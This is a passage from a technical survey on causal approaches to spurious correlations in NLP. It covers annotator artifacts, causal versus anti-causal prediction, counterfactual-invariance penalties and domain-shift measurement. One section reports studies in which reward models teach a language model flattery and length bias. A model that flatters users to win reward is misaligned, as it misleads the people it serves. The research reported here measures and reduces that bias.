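|---|---|---|---|---|
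| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2 | 56.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9 | 84.5 |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), while the other two gains are statistically significant. In MNLI, the writer is not a common cause in the usual sense, because each writer wrote hypotheses for all three labels. The writer's identifier can still help because writers express the same label differently.

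BERT could often recognize prolific writers without being given their identifiers. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA but below 0.5 for the top writers in MNLI.

Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples from writers whose work it had not seen in training. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on examples from five small groups of new writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On the other two datasets, it fell for some groups and rose for others. To check whether the new writers had written harder examples, they moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training set while keeping the set the same size. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points for both question datasets, which difficulty alone would not explain. It hardly changed for MNLI, where the differences between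 writers seem to come mostly from difficulty. Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on examples from writers who contributed nothing to the training data.

### Causal and anti-causal prediction

Predicting a label that the text helped to cause is *causal prediction*. Predicting a label that helped to cause the text is *anti-causal prediction*. In both cases the model receives X and outputs Y, and only the direction of the arrow in the data-generating process differs. Jin and colleagues classify common language tasks in this way:

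| Task | What came first | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing an article | The article | Causal |
| Marking the grammar of a sentence | The sentence | Causal |
| Identifying a trait of the author | The trait | Anti-causal |
| Classifying the sentiment of a review | The reviewer's sentiment | Anti-causal |
| Identifying intent, if the writer stated it beforehand | The intent | Anti-causal |
| Identifying intent, if someone else annotated the text | The text | Causal |
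| Answering questions in SQuAD | The passage with the answer | Anti-causal |
| Answering questions in Natural Questions | The question, from a search query | Causal |

Translation can also be causal or anti-causal. A model that translates English into Spanish makes a causal prediction if the English sentence was the original, and an anti-causal one if a translator produced it from Spanish. Translation datasets usually contain both kinds of sentence pair.

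Jin and colleagues expect the direction to matter because of the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*. According to this principle, the process that produces a cause carries no information about the process that turns it into an effect, and either can change without the other. The principle holds when one person writes a question and a stranger answers it, but fails if a teacher adapts her questions to what she knows about the class.

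### Tests of the principle

If the principle holds, describing the cause first and then the effect should take no more space than the reverse. Write L for the length of the shortest description, in bits. For translations, the prediction is

L(original) + L(translation | original) ≤ L(translation) + L(original | translation).

Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so Jin and colleagues approximated them by dividing each dataset into ten blocks of increasing size, training a model on the earlier blocks, and counting the bits needed to encode the next block. They did this for six datasets whose original language they knew.

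The prediction held in five of the datasets. For English originals translated into Spanish, the description took 2,080 kilobits starting with English and 2,427 starting with Spanish. The prediction failed for French originals translated into English, where the description took 759 kilobits starting with French and 703 starting with English. The English–French results support the prediction less than the count suggests, because starting with English gave the shorter description whichever language was the original. The compression test may have detected a difference between those two languages rather than the direction of translation. For the other two language pairs, the shorter description started with the original language. Jin and colleagues had no reliable way to test statistical significance.

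The principle also suggests when *semi-supervised learning*, which adds unlabeled texts to the training data, should help. These texts improve a model's knowledge of P(X). In causal prediction, P(X) should carry no information about P(Y | X), so the texts should not help, but in anti-causal prediction they may. Jin and colleagues tested this with English sentences and an encrypted copy, adding random noise to whichever was to be the effect. Semi-supervised learning raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with the correct output, by 38 points in the anti-causal direction and by 2 to 4 in the causal one. However, some of the anti-causal gain may have come from the similarity between the extra training, which included removing noise from text, and the anti-causal task, which was to recover the clean version from the noisy one.

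They also collected published results. *Domain adaptation* here means further training on a small labeled sample from the new domain. It should work better for causal prediction, where P(Y | X) can stay the same when P(X) changes.

| Method | Causal: mean gain (results) | Anti-causal: mean gain (results) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | 0.04 (55) | 1.70 (50) | 0.011 |
| Domain adaptation | 5.18 (22) | 1.26 (11) | 0.023 |

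Both differences are consistent with the principle, but the tasks being compared, such as parsing and sentiment classification, also differ in other ways. The gains varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of 4.23 for semi-supervised learning on causal tasks. Jin and colleagues add that researchers have worked harder on some tasks than others, and that selective publication may have affected the averages.

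### Sentiment labels can have either direction

Jin and colleagues classify review sentiment as anti-causal because the opinion precedes the review. But a reviewer might write down the good and bad points first, then weigh them to choose a star rating. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to distinguish these cases using the peak-end rule from psychology. Under this rule, people who judge an experience quickly give most weight to its most intense moment and its end.

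A sentiment classifier scored each sentence of a review from 1 to 5, giving s₁, …, sₙ. With Y as the star rating, Lyu and colleagues computed two distances:

λ₁ = |Y − (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n|

λ₂ = |Y − (s_peak + sₙ)/2|

Here s_peak is the score furthest from the neutral value of 3. If λ₁ was smaller, they classified the review as a cause of the rating, and if λ₂ was smaller, as an effect. One four-star restaurant review had sentence scores of 4.57, 4.67, 4.53, 4.20 and 1.60. The average, 3.91, is closer to 4 than the mean of peak and end, 3.14, so they classified this review as a cause of the rating.

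By this measure, the text came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. These shares are weak evidence about what the reviewers did, because nobody asked them and a measure unrelated to causal direction could also split the reviews roughly in half.

Lyu and colleagues support their classification with an experiment in which they gave language models one of two causal stories about a review. On Yelp reviews classified as rating first, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 76.8 with the matching story and 72.5 with the other. On those classified as text first, it scored lower with the matching story, 54.2 compared with 58.6. GPT-3.5 did better with the matching story on the text-first reviews and equally well with either story on the rating-first reviews. These results only partly support the classification, but the causal direction still depends on how the labels were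 made. If a company hires annotators to read the same reviews and label them, the text causes the new labels, whatever the original reviewers did.

### Mixed and uncertain graphs

A single NLI dataset can seem to call for both causal directions, from label to text and from text to label. SNLI writers were given a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, so the assigned label helped to cause the hypothesis, and editing the hypothesis afterwards cannot change that label. But deleting "not" from the hypothesis may change the correct label, the one a careful reader would give. The assigned and correct labels are separate variables that agree as long as the writer does the task properly. The assigned label explains why writers used so much negation, but the correct label is the relevant one when Joshi and colleagues call negation a necessary feature.

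An analyst who is unsure of the causal graph can draw each plausible version and check whether the conclusion holds in all of them. Veitch and colleagues show that the choice of graph can matter, because different graphs imply different independence conditions for a model that ignores the cue. Training a model to meet the wrong condition may leave it reliant on the cue or make it discard useful information. Adding variables to the graph does not remove all doubt. Feder and colleagues expect unmeasured common causes to be widespread in language data, since an author's intentions shape the whole text and often the label too.

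Collection records are usually the best evidence for choosing between causal graphs. The instructions, the order of the steps, the writers' identifiers and the rejected examples can each rule out some arrows. Jin and colleagues suggest recording the causal direction of every example, so that later users can split a mixed dataset by direction. They also propose inferring an unknown direction from description lengths or from the gains of semi-supervised learning, but the English–French results show how this inference can go wrong.

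If collection is still under way, the collectors can run an experiment in which a random half of the writers get a target label and the rest write any related sentence, which a separate group then labels. If negation predicted contradiction much more strongly in the sentences written to a target label, the procedure would have caused the difference.

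## Counterfactual invariance and its test in ordinary data

An analyst can use a causal graph to work out how a model that ignores the cue would behave on existing data. Veitch and colleagues did this for text classifiers. Researchers often test a classifier by changing a detail that should not matter, such as replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food". Veitch and colleagues asked how to train a classifier to pass such tests when edited texts are hard to obtain, and whether passing them improves accuracy in a new domain.

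### The definition

Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if the cue had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except perhaps in cases that have probability zero. In the film-review example, the classifier must give a review the same score whichever site the reviewer posted it on. This is a condition on the prediction, whereas the invariance that Eisenstein defined concerns the label. A classifier that calls every review positive meets the condition too, so the goal is the most accurate classifier among the invariant ones.

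Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts to show what an invariant classifier can use. X_free is the part that the cue does not affect, X_cue is the part that has no causal connection with the label, and X_both is the part connected with both cue and label. They illustrate X_both with film reviews in which the cue is the film's genre. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres, whether his name appears in a review depends on the combination of genre and rating.

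For cues with discrete values, they prove that X_free exists and that a classifier is invariant exactly when it depends only on X_free. The proof does not require specifying which words belong to X_free.

### What invariance implies for the observed data

A dataset contains only one version of each text, so we cannot directly check whether a classifier meets the definition. The causal graph determines whether X_free is independent of the cue, and any such independence also holds for the predictions of a classifier that uses only X_free. Veitch and colleagues call this condition a signature of invariance. Below, A ⊥ B means that A and B are independent, and A ⊥ B | C means that they are independent among cases with the same value of C.

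Two variables in a graph can be associated only if an open path connects them. A collider closes a path unless the analyst holds the collider or one of its effects fixed. Any other variable on the path closes it only if the analyst holds that variable fixed.

In the anti-causal graph, every path from X_free to the cue passes through Y first, and Y is not a collider there because an arrow runs from Y to X_free. Holding Y fixed therefore closes every path, whether the association between label and cue comes from confounding or selection. The signature is

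f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

Suppose half of the film reviews are on each site, 80% of those on site A are positive, and 20% of those on site B are. A classifier that uses only the reviewer's opinion labels 90% of the positive reviews and 90% of the negative ones correctly. Its predictions look like this:

| Share predicted positive | Site A (%) | Site B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Among positive reviews | 90 | 90 |
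| Among negative reviews | 10 | 10 |
| Among all reviews | 74 | 26 |

The first two rows match across the sites, as the signature requires. The last row differs, even though the classifier ignores the site, because site A has more positive reviews.

The signature changes when the text causes the label. In the example of helpful votes, the type of product is a common cause of the votes (Y) and the review's sentiment (Z). The paths from X_free to Z now have arrows coming into Y from both sides. Y is a collider, so the paths are closed as long as nobody holds Y fixed, and the signature is

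f(X) ⊥ Z.

Holding Y fixed would open these paths. If an uninformative review has many helpful votes, it is probably a book review, because book buyers vote more readily. It is probably also positive, since books get more positive reviews. So informativeness and sentiment are associated among reviews with many votes, even if they are independent across all reviews.

Selection in the causal direction needs an extra condition. The filter is a collider between Y and Z, so restricting the data to texts that passed it opens a path from X_free through Y and the filter to Z. Holding Y fixed closes that path but may open another, which runs from X_free through Y and X_both to Z. To rule this out, Veitch and colleagues assume that the association is *purely spurious*:

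Y ⊥ X | X_free, Z.

This means that, given X_free and the cue, the rest of the text provides no further information about the label. If this condition holds and there is no confounding, the signature is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. None of the three results applies to a dataset of this kind that has both confounding and selection.

When Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness. The condition f(X) ⊥ Z is then demographic parity (equal rates of each prediction across groups), and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is equalized odds (equal error rates across groups). The causal graph determines whether counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity or equalized odds, and Veitch and colleagues leave open whether that is an ethically sound way to choose between them.

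### Why a classifier can pass without being invariant

If the graph is correct, a classifier that fails the right signature is not invariant. One that passes may still rely on the cue, because the signature compares groups of texts, while invariance must hold for each text. For example, a classifier might call short reviews positive on site A and long reviews positive on site B. If half of the reviews on each site are short, it predicts "positive" equally often on both, but moving any review to the other site would reverse the classifier's prediction.

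Veitch and colleagues also mention two other problems. The training data may lack some values of the cue, such as a third site, or the analyst may have left a common cause of the cue and the text out of the graph. In either case, the predictions can look independent of the cue even though the cue affects them.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, consider a cue and a prediction that each have two values. If half of the predictions are positive for each value of the cue, the share of predictions that would stay the same if the cue changed could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the observed data would be identical in every case. More generally, they prove that no set of independence conditions puts a lower limit on that share.

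An accurate classifier can satisfy the conditional signature especially easily. If a classifier makes no errors, its prediction cannot vary once Y is fixed, so it satisfies the signature for every cue, including the cues it uses.

### The penalty, and the harm from choosing the wrong one

To push a classifier towards the signature, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training objective:

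prediction loss + λ · penalty,

where λ sets the strength. The penalty uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. For distributions P and Q it is

MMD(P, Q) = max over g of [average of g under P − average of g under Q],

where g ranges over a large class of smooth functions. With a suitable class, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For a cue and a label that each take the values 0 and 1, the two penalties are

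marginal penalty = MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1))

conditional penalty = Σ_y MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = y), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = y)).

The marginal penalty suits data in which the text causes the label and the association comes from confounding. The conditional penalty suits anti-causal data and data in which the association is purely spurious and comes from selection. Training computes the penalty on each batch, so every training text needs a recorded value for the cue or a proxy for it. Training requires no edited texts, and the finished classifier does not need the cue as an input.

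The film-review data are anti-causal, and applying the marginal penalty to them can make a classifier less accurate and reliant on the site. The classifier that ignores the site predicts "positive" for 74% of the reviews on site A and 26% on site B, so it incurs the penalty. Predictions that carry no information about the verdict would remove this difference. So would predicting "positive" less readily on site A, where positive reviews are more common. For example, a classifier could predict "positive" for 60% of positive and 10% of negative reviews on site A, but for 90% and 40% on site B. Half of its predictions would then be positive on each site, so it would avoid the penalty, but its accuracy would be 66% rather than 90%.

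The opposite mistake is to apply the conditional penalty when the text causes the label and a common cause links the label to the cue. In that case, a classifier that uses only X_free can violate the conditional signature, so the penalty may remove information that the classifier could legitimately use.

### What invariance guarantees in a new domain

Veitch and colleagues call two domains *causally compatible* if they have the same causal graph and label proportions, and differ only in the distribution of the common cause or in the rule for entry into the dataset. For example, fans might move from site A to site B while the overall share of positive reviews stays the same. The definition holds label proportions fixed because changing them affects a classifier's average loss even if there is no cue.

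Take the invariant classifier with the lowest loss in the training domain. Veitch and colleagues prove that it also has the lowest loss of any invariant classifier in every causally compatible domain, if one of these descriptions fits:

- the data are anti-causal;
- the text causes the label, the association comes from selection alone, and it is purely spurious;
- the text causes the label, the association comes from confounding alone, it is purely spurious, and the common cause U has an effect on the label that simply adds to the effect of X_free.

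The loss can be squared error or cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. For either, the best invariant prediction comes from the probability of the label given X_free. In the anti-causal case, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y | X_free) ∝ P(X_free | Y) · P(Y).

The first factor describes how opinions become text, which the shift does not change, and the second is fixed by assumption. The best prediction is therefore the same in both domains.

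The additivity condition rules out cases where, for example, a detailed review earns extra helpful votes if the product is a book but not if it is a pair of shoes. In such a case, the best prediction from the amount of detail depends on what share of the reviews are about books. A classifier fitted where books are rare will be wrong where they are common, even if it ignores sentiment.

This guarantee holds only among invariant classifiers. A classifier that uses the cue may beat them all in every compatible domain. Suppose site A automatically adds a gold star to the text of each positive review and site B never does. A star then proves that a review is positive, even if the mix of reviewers changes. An invariant classifier has to ignore the star, because it would be absent if the same person had posted on site B. Veitch and colleagues use a case with this structure to show that the best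 invariant classifier does not always have the lowest worst-case loss.

The invariant classifier has the lowest worst-case loss if the association is purely spurious, one of the three descriptions above fits, and every value of the cue that occurs with one label also occurs with another. Under these conditions, a classifier can gain from the cue only through its association with the label. In some compatible domain, that association is reversed, and a classifier that uses the cue does worse than the invariant one.

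Even if a classifier is not invariant for each text, the conditional signature is useful for anti-causal data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a software library for shifts of this kind, derives the distribution of predictions as

P(f(X) = ŷ) = Σ_y P(f(X) = ŷ | Y = y) · P(Y = y).

This sum does not include the association between label and cue. In the film-review example, the classifier that is right 90% of the time for each label on each site stays 90% accurate however many positive reviews move from one site to the other. So Fawkes and Evans's objection matters a great deal if the goal is to treat each individual text the same way, but much less if the goal is only stable accuracy under this shift.

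### Tests with invented and natural cues

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties with BERT. In the first experiment, they used an artificial cue so that they could produce exact counterfactuals. They took 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, kept the first 20 tokens of each, and labeled a review positive if it had four or five stars. They then randomly assigned each review one of two suffixes and attached it to "the" and one other common word ("a" in the paper's main text, "and" in its appendix), so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". They resampled the reviews to associate the suffix with the rating, which left 13,315 for training.

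Since the reviewers wrote their texts to explain their ratings, the data are anti-causal, and the conditional penalty should work better than the marginal one. To test this, Veitch and colleagues swapped the suffixes in the test reviews and counted how often the predicted label changed. It changed as little as 1.4% of the time with the conditional penalty, with little loss of accuracy, and 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities insensitive to the suffix, but it made accuracy on ordinary reviews very low.

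For a more natural cue, they used the sentiment of the review, with one or two stars counting as negative and four or five as positive. They built two datasets:

- Causal: the label was whether a review had received many helpful votes, with 58,393 training examples.
- Anti-causal: the label was whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", with 157,616 training examples.

In both datasets, they set the association to 0.3, so 30% of the positive reviews had Y = 1 and 30% of the negative reviews had Y = 0. A value of 0.5 would mean no association. They then replaced positive adjectives in the test reviews with negative ones, and vice versa. In each dataset, the penalty that matched the causal graph made the predicted probabilities less sensitive to this swap. The marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive on the anti-causal data, as expected if it had learned to use sentiment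 in reverse. Swapping adjectives changes only some of the ways sentiment affects a text, so these counterfactuals are much rougher than the swapped suffixes.

Veitch and colleagues used the same datasets to test domain shift, keeping the association at 0.3 in the training data and creating test sets in which it ranged up to 0.8. The accuracy of classifiers trained without a penalty fell steeply, and on the causal data it was worse than chance at 0.8. Classifiers with the matching penalty were the most robust to the shift, though they were somewhat less accurate at 0.3, where relying on sentiment still helped.

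Veitch and colleagues created part of the association in the causal dataset by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. Sentiment therefore affected the label directly, so the experiment shows less about real common causes, such as product type.

For MNLI, the cue was whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. The writers composed each hypothesis to fit a given label, so the data are anti-causal. Veitch and colleagues divided the examples into six groups, one for each combination of label and cue, and measured accuracy on the worst group. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy considerably and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training. If the conditional penalty was too strong, the classifier gave the same answer to every pair, so its worst-group accuracy was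 zero.

Despite this result, the classifier may still be using negation, and it should, because negation is a necessary feature in Joshi and colleagues' sense. A classifier that made no errors would use negation and still satisfy the conditional signature. The penalty probably helped by making errors about equally common with and without negation, which is a reasonable goal for a necessary feature but is not counterfactual invariance.

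### Richer graphs and harder cues

The main limitation Veitch and colleagues state is that their graphs require X_free and the cue to have no common cause of their own. Suppose fans write longer reviews and also prefer site A. The site has no effect on length, so an invariant classifier may use length. But long reviews are more common on site A even among reviews with the same verdict, so the conditional penalty will discourage the classifier from using length.

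Fawkes and Evans provide a way round this if someone has recorded the common cause. They prove that an invariant classifier must satisfy

f(X) ⊥ Z | S

for every set of variables S that would let an analyst compute the effect of the cue on the prediction from ordinary records. In the example, S could be the kind of reviewer, and the predictions should then be independent of the site among fans and among casual viewers. The signatures for the simpler graphs are special cases.

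Their other main result is that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those that take no input affected by the cue. If the cue affects every variable, an invariant classifier must give the same answer to every text. The suffix experiment is an exception because, although the cue changes the token "the", removing the suffix recovers the original word. There is no such simple way to undo a cue such as tone, which may influence every sentence.

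### Reweighting before penalizing

Estimating the conditional penalty can also be difficult in practice, because it requires dividing each batch by label as well as by cue. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, avoid this by first reweighting the data. An example with label y and cue z gets the weight

u(y, z) = P(Y = y) · P(Z = z) / P(Y = y, Z = z).

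In the film-review example, positive reviews from site A make up 40% of the data and get a weight of 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. Negative reviews from site A make up 10% and get a weight of 2.5. After weighting, each site has as many positive as negative reviews, so label and cue are independent. The invariant classifier now predicts "positive" for half of the reviews on each site, so training on the weighted data can use the marginal penalty without penalizing this classifier.

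Makar and colleagues assume a narrower graph than Veitch and colleagues. The data are anti-causal, the label and cue do not affect each other, and the label affects the input only through a part of it that the cue does not change. They prove that, under these assumptions, the best classifier for the reweighted population has the same expected loss however the association between label and cue changes. They also show that when invariance is imperfect, the loss in a shifted domain exceeds the loss in the reweighted population by less than 2τ, provided that the remaining discrepancy is at most τ and the label can be recovered from the model's internal representation.

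They tested the method on images, not text. One experiment involved detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the spurious cue. In the training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. In the shifted test data, half of each group had it. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

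| Training method | Shifted data | Data like the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting and marginal penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Reweighting alone | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Marginal penalty without reweighting | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The marginal penalty without reweighting gave fairly stable but mediocre results, as the theory predicts. The conditional penalty did no better, even though it is consistent with the causal graph. Makar and colleagues suspect that small batches made its estimates unstable, and additional experiments supported this. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024 examples, which may be one reason the conditional penalty worked well for them.

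Makar and colleagues also warn that a model can overfit the penalty, making the discrepancy look smaller in training than it is. They therefore measured the discrepancy on held-out data, rejected any model whose discrepancy differed significantly from zero, and chose the most accurate of the rest.

Researchers have proposed other measures of conditional dependence in place of the MMD. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) introduces one that, under certain technical conditions, is zero exactly when conditional independence holds, and *DISCO* (2025) uses conditional distance correlation. Even with a better estimate of the signature, a model can satisfy the signature without being counterfactually invariant.

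### From classifiers to language models that write answers

Developers often train a language model using scores from a *reward model*, which is itself trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people tended to choose longer answers, the reward model may reward length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied both penalties to reward models. For a cue such as length, they sorted the answers into bins and summed the MMD over all pairs of bins. In their causal graph, the answer causes the human preference, which implies the marginal penalty, but they also tried a conditional version that treats chosen and rejected answers separately.

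To test flattery, they added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer in 80% of the training pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%. They then trained a version of Llama-3 8B with each reward model and measured the share of test prompts for which all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. They also tested sentiment classification on film reviews edited to associate sentiment with a topic such as music or acting, and they tested for discrimination by age, race and gender in decisions.

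| Reward model | Flattery (%) | Accuracy on reviews that mention the topic (%) | Discrimination score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.7 | 72–76 | 0.121 |
| Marginal penalty | 62.6 | 86–89 | 0.058 |
| Conditional penalty | 19.8 | 56–61 | 0.084 |

The conditional penalty reduced flattery far more. It fits this dataset, despite the apparent conflict with the graph, because Wang and colleagues placed the phrase according to which answer had already been chosen, so the label came before the cue. The conditional penalty was a poor choice for the film reviews, where it made the model less accurate than no penalty at all. A single graph for "human preferences" is evidently too coarse to determine which penalty to use for every cue.

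Two papers from 2026 avoid part of the gap between signature and invariance by constructing counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) assumes anti-causal data and uses a language model to rewrite each incoming text so that the cue takes a chosen value. The result depends on how well the rewriting preserves the rest of the text, as it does in tests that edit the text directly.

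Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, deal with open-ended answers, where there is no label and two good answers rarely have the same wording. So they require only that the advice, assumptions and tone have about the same distribution under both versions of a prompt. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender mentioned, and labeled each pair by whether the difference should matter. They enforced invariance only on pairs where it should not, because a medical question, for example, may need a different answer for a woman than for a man.

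A reward model's scores for two different prompts may not be comparable. In their most successful method, Demir and colleagues therefore took the answers to the prompt about a man, changed the gendered words, and scored them under the prompt about a woman, along with the original answers to that prompt. They did the same in the other direction and penalized any difference between the average scores.

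They started with a small Qwen model fine-tuned on data without references to people, and found that ordinary reinforcement learning made its answers more helpful but also more dependent on race and gender. All four of their methods slowed the growth of this dependence, but none prevented it. One method, which matched the model's word-by-word probabilities under the two prompts, did well on benchmarks with fixed answer choices but much worse on free-form answers. Its answers to the two prompts began alike and then diverged.

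## What a domain shift does to a model that uses the cue

When the association between cue and label changes, how much accuracy a model loses depends on how heavily it weights the cue relative to the rest of the text. For anti-causal data, Bayes' rule gives the weight that ordinary training encourages.

### The log-odds rule

The *log-odds* of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), using natural logarithms. They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it.

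Suppose the label Y is 0 or 1 and affects the text X only through its content, X_free, while the cue Z affects only the rest of the text. Among texts with the same label, content and cue are then independent. For a text whose cue has the value z, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y = 1 | X) / P(Y = 0 | X) = [P(Y = 1 | X_free) / P(Y = 0 | X_free)] · [P(Z = z | Y = 1) / P(Z = z | Y = 0)].

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

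log-odds given the text = log-odds given the content + λ(z),

λ(z) = log [P(Z = z | Y = 1) / P(Z = z | Y = 0)].

Matton, Picard and colleagues prove this rule in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, where they argue for correcting predictions with edited texts. The rule describes a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly, which real models only approximate.

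Changing the cue from one value to another moves the log-odds of every text by the same amount. After a domain shift, the correct λ(z) is different, but the model still adds the old one.

The rule fails if content and cue are associated among texts with the same label, as in the earlier example of fans who write longer reviews and also prefer site A. The site's contribution then depends on the length of the review, so it can't be given as a single number.

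### The rule applied to film reviews

Suppose half of the reviews are positive (Y = 1) and the content of each review gives log-odds of either 1.5 or −1.5. A classifier that uses only the content is then right 82% of the time. Suppose also that 95% of positive reviews come from site A and 95% of negative ones from site B. Then λ(A) = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and λ(B) = −2.94.

The site contributes more to the log-odds (2.94) than the content does (1.5), so the model always predicts the label that the site indicates. For example, a review on site A with hostile content gets log-odds of −1.5 + 2.94 = 1.44, or an 81% probability of being positive. The model's accuracy is therefore the share of reviews whose site matches their verdict. In the table, confidence is the average probability the model assigns to its predicted label.

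| Reviews the model meets | Accuracy using the site (%) | Confidence (%) | Accuracy from content alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 95 | 95 | 82 |
| Site independent of verdict | 50 | 90 | 82 |
| Association reversed | 5 | 85 | 82 |
| Opponent sets the site name | 0 | 84 | 82 |

The model's confidence falls by only 10 points when the association reverses, so a developer who monitored confidence alone would get little warning. But the site is still a useful cue after a small shift, and the model beats the content classifier as long as the site matches more than 82% of verdicts.

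A model can also rely on the cue without losing any accuracy. In the version of this example used to explain the signatures of invariance, the site agreed with 80% of verdicts and the content with 90%. The rule gives log-odds of ±1.39 for the site and ±2.20 for the content, so the predicted label always follows the content. Moving a favourable review from site A to site B lowers its probability of being positive from 97% to 69% but doesn't change the label, and even an opponent who controls the site name cannot reduce accuracy. Real reviews vary in how clear their content is, and the cue determines the label only when it is stronger evidence than the content.

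Matton and colleagues planted cues of the same strength in the fine-tuning data of six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged solutions to mathematics problems. The sentence "I think this solution is incorrect" ended 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. Half of the remaining solutions ended with an opinion that the solution was correct, and half with a statement that the writer was unsure. By the log-odds rule, the statement of uncertainty is as strong a sign of a correct solution as the favourable opinion, with λ = 2.94 for both. In the other task, the models distinguished biographies of attorneys from those of paralegals, where 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women.

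On test sets with the associations reversed, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.062 for the mathematics task and 0.271 for the biographies, where 0.5 is chance. Models fine-tuned on balanced data scored 0.688 and 0.938 on the same test sets. These figures are for fine-tuning on the input text as well as the label. The mathematics models ranked almost every incorrect solution above the correct ones. The biography models probably scored higher because the content of a biography is better evidence for its label, as the balanced models' scores suggest.

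### Source drop and target drop

In these experiments, the researchers knew what had changed because they had changed it. With an ordinary shift, such as from film reviews to restaurant reviews, accuracy may fall because restaurant reviews are harder to classify, rather than because the model relied on a spurious correlation.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, argue that researchers should compare a model's performance in the new domain with two reference points:

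- *source drop*: the model's performance in its training domain minus its performance in the new domain;
- *target drop*: the performance of a model trained in the new domain minus that of the original model there.

Suppose a classifier trained on film reviews scores 90% on film reviews and 80% on restaurant reviews, and a classifier trained on restaurant reviews also scores 80% on restaurant reviews. The source drop, which is the fall in the film classifier's score between domains, is 10 points. The target drop, which is the gap between the two classifiers on restaurant reviews, is zero, so restaurant reviews are probably harder to classify. If the film classifier scored 80% in both domains but the restaurant classifier scored 90% on restaurant reviews, the source drop would be zero even though the film classifier had transferred poorly.

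Calderon and colleagues measured both drops on seven language tasks, with more than 14,000 domain shifts. Fine-tuned models did better within a domain, while large language models given only a few examples often did better across domains. Both kinds lost performance after shifts. These comparisons do not separate the effect of spurious correlations from other reasons for poor transfer. In *Domain Generalization*, Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022) call one such reason diversity shift, in which the new data have a different style, and contrast it with correlation shift, in which the relation between the label and its surroundings changes.

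We can also calculate the two drops for the example with the 95% cue. The reference model in each new domain is a model that ordinary training in that domain would produce.

| New domain | Classifier | Source drop (points) | Target drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site independent of verdict | Uses the site | 45 | 32 |
| Site independent of verdict | Content only | 0 | 0 |
| Association reversed | Uses the site | 90 | 90 |
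| Association reversed | Content only | 0 | 13 |

When the site becomes independent of the verdict, 13 of the 45 points lost are unavoidable, because the site no longer carries information and no model can score above 82%. The model loses the other 32 because it still follows the site. In the last row, the target drop is positive even though the content classifier has not deteriorated, because the reference model has learned the reversed association and scores 95%. A positive target drop may therefore mean that the reference model itself uses a spurious correlation.

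*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) makes a similar distinction in a simulation. A predictor derived from the true target distribution sets the upper limit on performance for any predictor with the same information, and this limit changes as the task becomes easier or harder. In practice, a reference model trained on a small sample may fall short of the limit, which makes the measured target drop too small.

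### Changes in the texts and changes in their labels

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a drop in performance into the part due to changes in the inputs, P(X), and the part due to changes in the relation between inputs and labels, P(Y | X). The method requires labeled examples from the new domain, but only enough to evaluate the model, not to train another one.

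Let R_train(x) and R_new(x) be the model's average loss on input x in the two domains. Comparing them makes sense only for inputs that occur in both, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the distributions of inputs in the training domain and the new one. Writing E_p, E_q and E_s for averages under the three distributions, the increase in loss is the sum of three parts:

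- harder familiar inputs: E_s[R_train] − E_p[R_train];
- changed relation between input and label: E_s[R_new − R_train];
- unfamiliar inputs: E_q[R_new] − E_s[R_new].

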